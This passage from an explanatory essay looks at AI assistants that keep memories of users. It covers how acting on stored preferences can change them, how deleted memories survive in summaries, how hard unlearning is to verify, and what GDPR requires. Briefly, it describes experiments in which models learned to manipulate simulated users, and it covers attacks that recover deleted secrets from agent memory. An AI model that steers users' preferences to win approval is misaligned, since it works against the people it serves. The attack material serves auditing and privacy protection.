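Acting on someone's earlier preferences can also change what they want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step at −10.

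Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five others:

| What the assistant maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Scores from the preferences the person would have had without it | It can't help the person improve on that course, and it may still push Derek into poetry |
| Present scores, without altering how preferences develop | It can often do little or nothing |
| The immediate score only | It is less capable, and it may still learn to use clickbait |
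| Scores from one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Outcomes that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

ParetoUD, the last of these, also requires that no other acceptable course would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. It permits influence only if all versions would welcome it. In Bob's case, the versions disagree completely, so the assistant must do nothing.

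Some researchers have proposed avoiding the problem by making assistants plan less far ahead. This helps when influence takes time to raise scores, as it does with Bob's present scores. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, an assistant that maximises present scores will always have an incentive to cause the change, given a long enough horizon. But a system with a short horizon has no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets an immediate response and loses the user's trust later.

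Another reply is that people's preferences don't really change, and people only learn more about what they want. An assistant could then serve the preferences its user would have if fully informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that this leaves out genuine changes in values, including those that come from adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment. Serving current preferences instead brings back the incentive to manipulate them. A designer therefore still has to decide which kinds of change are legitimate.

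*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that people may also care about how things change, as well as how they are at any one moment. The statistics student, for example, might want full explanations now and shorter ones as she improves. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly. They also assume that the assistant has a "do nothing" action and that researchers know how preferences change, neither of which is easy to establish in practice. Their examples prove that each objective can fail or be too cautious, but don't show how often this would happen with real users.

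An incentive to change users comes from training or selecting a model for the approval it gets later, as in the experiments where models learned to manipulate simulated users. A notes file doesn't create that incentive, but it can still cause something like lock-in. If the assistant spends months following an old note that asks for short answers, the student may get used to them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that acting on a preference can change it, most often when the preference was weak or uncertain to begin with. Many preferences about an assistant's style are probably weak or uncertain.

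Carroll and colleagues find no objective that works in every situation, so the choice has to depend on the case. For answer length, following the student's current preference is a reasonable default because little is at stake and she can change her mind tomorrow. But Alice asked the assistant in advance to resist her later requests. The assistant could have asked her then what should count as a real change of mind, such as repeating the new request a day later.

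### Deleting an entry and everything made from it

Suppose the student wants the March note gone. In a notes file, the operator can delete the line. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that most of them forget only by lowering an entry's ranking as it ages. If an entry loses half its weight every month, the March note still has 1/128 of its original weight in October, and a search can return it when nothing else matches. Tools that delete the entry a user can see leave behind the summaries and embeddings made from it.

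Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model reveals after such a deletion in *AfterDeleteBench*. They gave an agent an invented secret, such as a private code, and the agent's software merged the stored records into a summary. They then deleted the original record and asked the agent for the secret. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, one direct question recovered the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of 200 more that used unfamiliar wording and types of secret. Comparison agents that went through the same steps without receiving the secret never produced it.

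The summary copied the records word for word, so in these cases the secret was certain to survive deletion. In a second experiment, the memory contained the parts of a code in separate entries, with a public rule for joining them, but never the whole code. Three models still put the full code together in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, none of them recovered the full code, but they usually revealed the remaining parts.

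Recovery fell to zero when the software also deleted every summary that had used the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. This required a complete list of the records used in each summary, which the system had in these tests. Few real systems are likely to have one, especially if a language model rewrites the notes many times. *From Rights to Runtime*, a design proposal for agents, calls this "cascade erasure" and also proposes giving the user a receipt for it.

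Saleh and colleagues also tested a filter to stop the agent from saving a deleted secret again. It stored a coded fingerprint of the exact text and blocked any new entry that matched. The filter didn't remove copies already in memory, and it couldn't recognise a paraphrase. For the student, it would block "prefers short answers" but not "likes brevity". If the operator keeps the March transcript, the next background review could save a paraphrase like that.

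Their results also show how a deletion test can pass by mistake. With one answer format, the scoring software found no recovered secrets from two of the models, although about three quarters of their replies contained the secret in a place the software didn't check. An auditor should therefore read the replies directly. A preference for short answers leaves no exact text to search for, so the auditor would need to compare answer lengths with those from a matching account that never had the March session.

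Editing a model's internal memory can conceal a deleted exchange better than telling the model to forget it, but traces may remain. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, modified Gemma 3, an open language model, so that the software recorded which cached results came from each exchange. To delete an exchange, the software excluded those results and recalculated the part of the model that reads them. The model disclosed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh only told it to forget. However, an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, because an exchange can affect the cached results of later exchanges before it is deleted.

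### What unlearning can verify

An operator can delete a whole personal adapter and its backups, but removing a single preference from an adapter or from shared weights is much harder. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model, ideally without retraining it from scratch.

The standard of comparison is a model trained without the data. Because training is partly random, a strict definition compares probabilities. For every set *T* of possible models, it requires that

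*e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model in T) / P(retrained model in T) ≤ e^ε*

If ε is 0, nobody could tell unlearning from retraining, while an ε of 0.1 means that any outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely after unlearning than after retraining. Researchers can prove such limits for simple models, such as linear ones, but large language models are too complex for those proofs.

To check whether information has been deleted from a language model, researchers mostly try to extract it or compare the model's answers with those of a model retrained without it. A successful extraction shows that the information is still there, but after a failed attempt, another might still succeed. After 300 independent attempts without success, an auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the same kind of attempt works less than about 1% of the time, but would not know how often other kinds work.

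Unlearning a common preference is even harder to verify than unlearning a secret code. Thousands of users ask for short answers, so a model that still gives them after unlearning one user's preference may have learned to do so from the others. One request among millions may also have had too little effect for any test to detect, even before unlearning.

Storing facts outside the weights makes deletion easier but doesn't guarantee it. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) examined models that look facts up in an external database. They caution that low leakage from the weights doesn't mean a deletion was complete, because the database may contain the same fact in different wording. In these models, what counts as deleted depends mostly on how thoroughly the database administrator searches for related entries. Their test databases held only 100 to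 240 facts each, and this search would be much harder in a full database with tens of millions.

### What the law requires

Four articles of the GDPR apply directly to stored preferences. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 15 gives people access to their data, Article 16 lets them have it corrected, and Article 17 lets them have it erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it or they withdraw the consent the company relied on to process it. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for data the company needs for a legal claim.

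An entry that says "prefers short answers" can become inaccurate, while a record of a dated request, such as "asked for short answers on March 12", will always be true. The right to correction also covers incomplete data, so the student could ask the company to add "between meetings" without having to prove that the note was wrong. Under the UK's version of the law, a company normally has one calendar month to respond, according to Society for Computers & Law's *When a Client Asks You to Correct What AI Says About Them*.

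Regulators have begun to apply these duties to AI memory. Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) for organisations that use agents, not for households. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the authority wants organisations to separate memories by user and by purpose, set strict time limits, and design memory so that people can see, correct and erase their data. Keeping data "just in case" may break the law, as Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains, and users' requests can cover logs as well as notes. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that organisations must be able to locate everything a request may cover. This is close to the audit's fifth question, which an organisation would struggle to answer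 if it didn't record where its summaries came from.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is at an earlier stage. Its January 2026 report on agents warns that wrong information in memory can make a system inaccurate at scale, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026). The report also recognises that complex data flows make it hard to find and correct someone's data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. But the ICO describes reports in this series as early thinking, not guidance. An ICO blog post, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), promises guidance in spring 2027 and says the regulator is also looking into personalised chatbots. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is responsible for several large technology companies, has been in talks with some of them about agents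 and personalised tools, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026).

None of this settles what a company must do about data in a model's weights. The ICO accepts that such data is harder to correct but doesn't excuse companies from the duty. The Society for Computers & Law article, by a reputation manager who helps people challenge false AI answers, reports that providers usually block a particular output and rarely correct the material behind it, so the claim can reappear when someone rewords the question. Those cases concern model outputs about people in general, and a note in a user's own account should be much easier to correct. The student can check the correction by asking the same statistics question in several wordings before and after it, and comparing the length of the answers.
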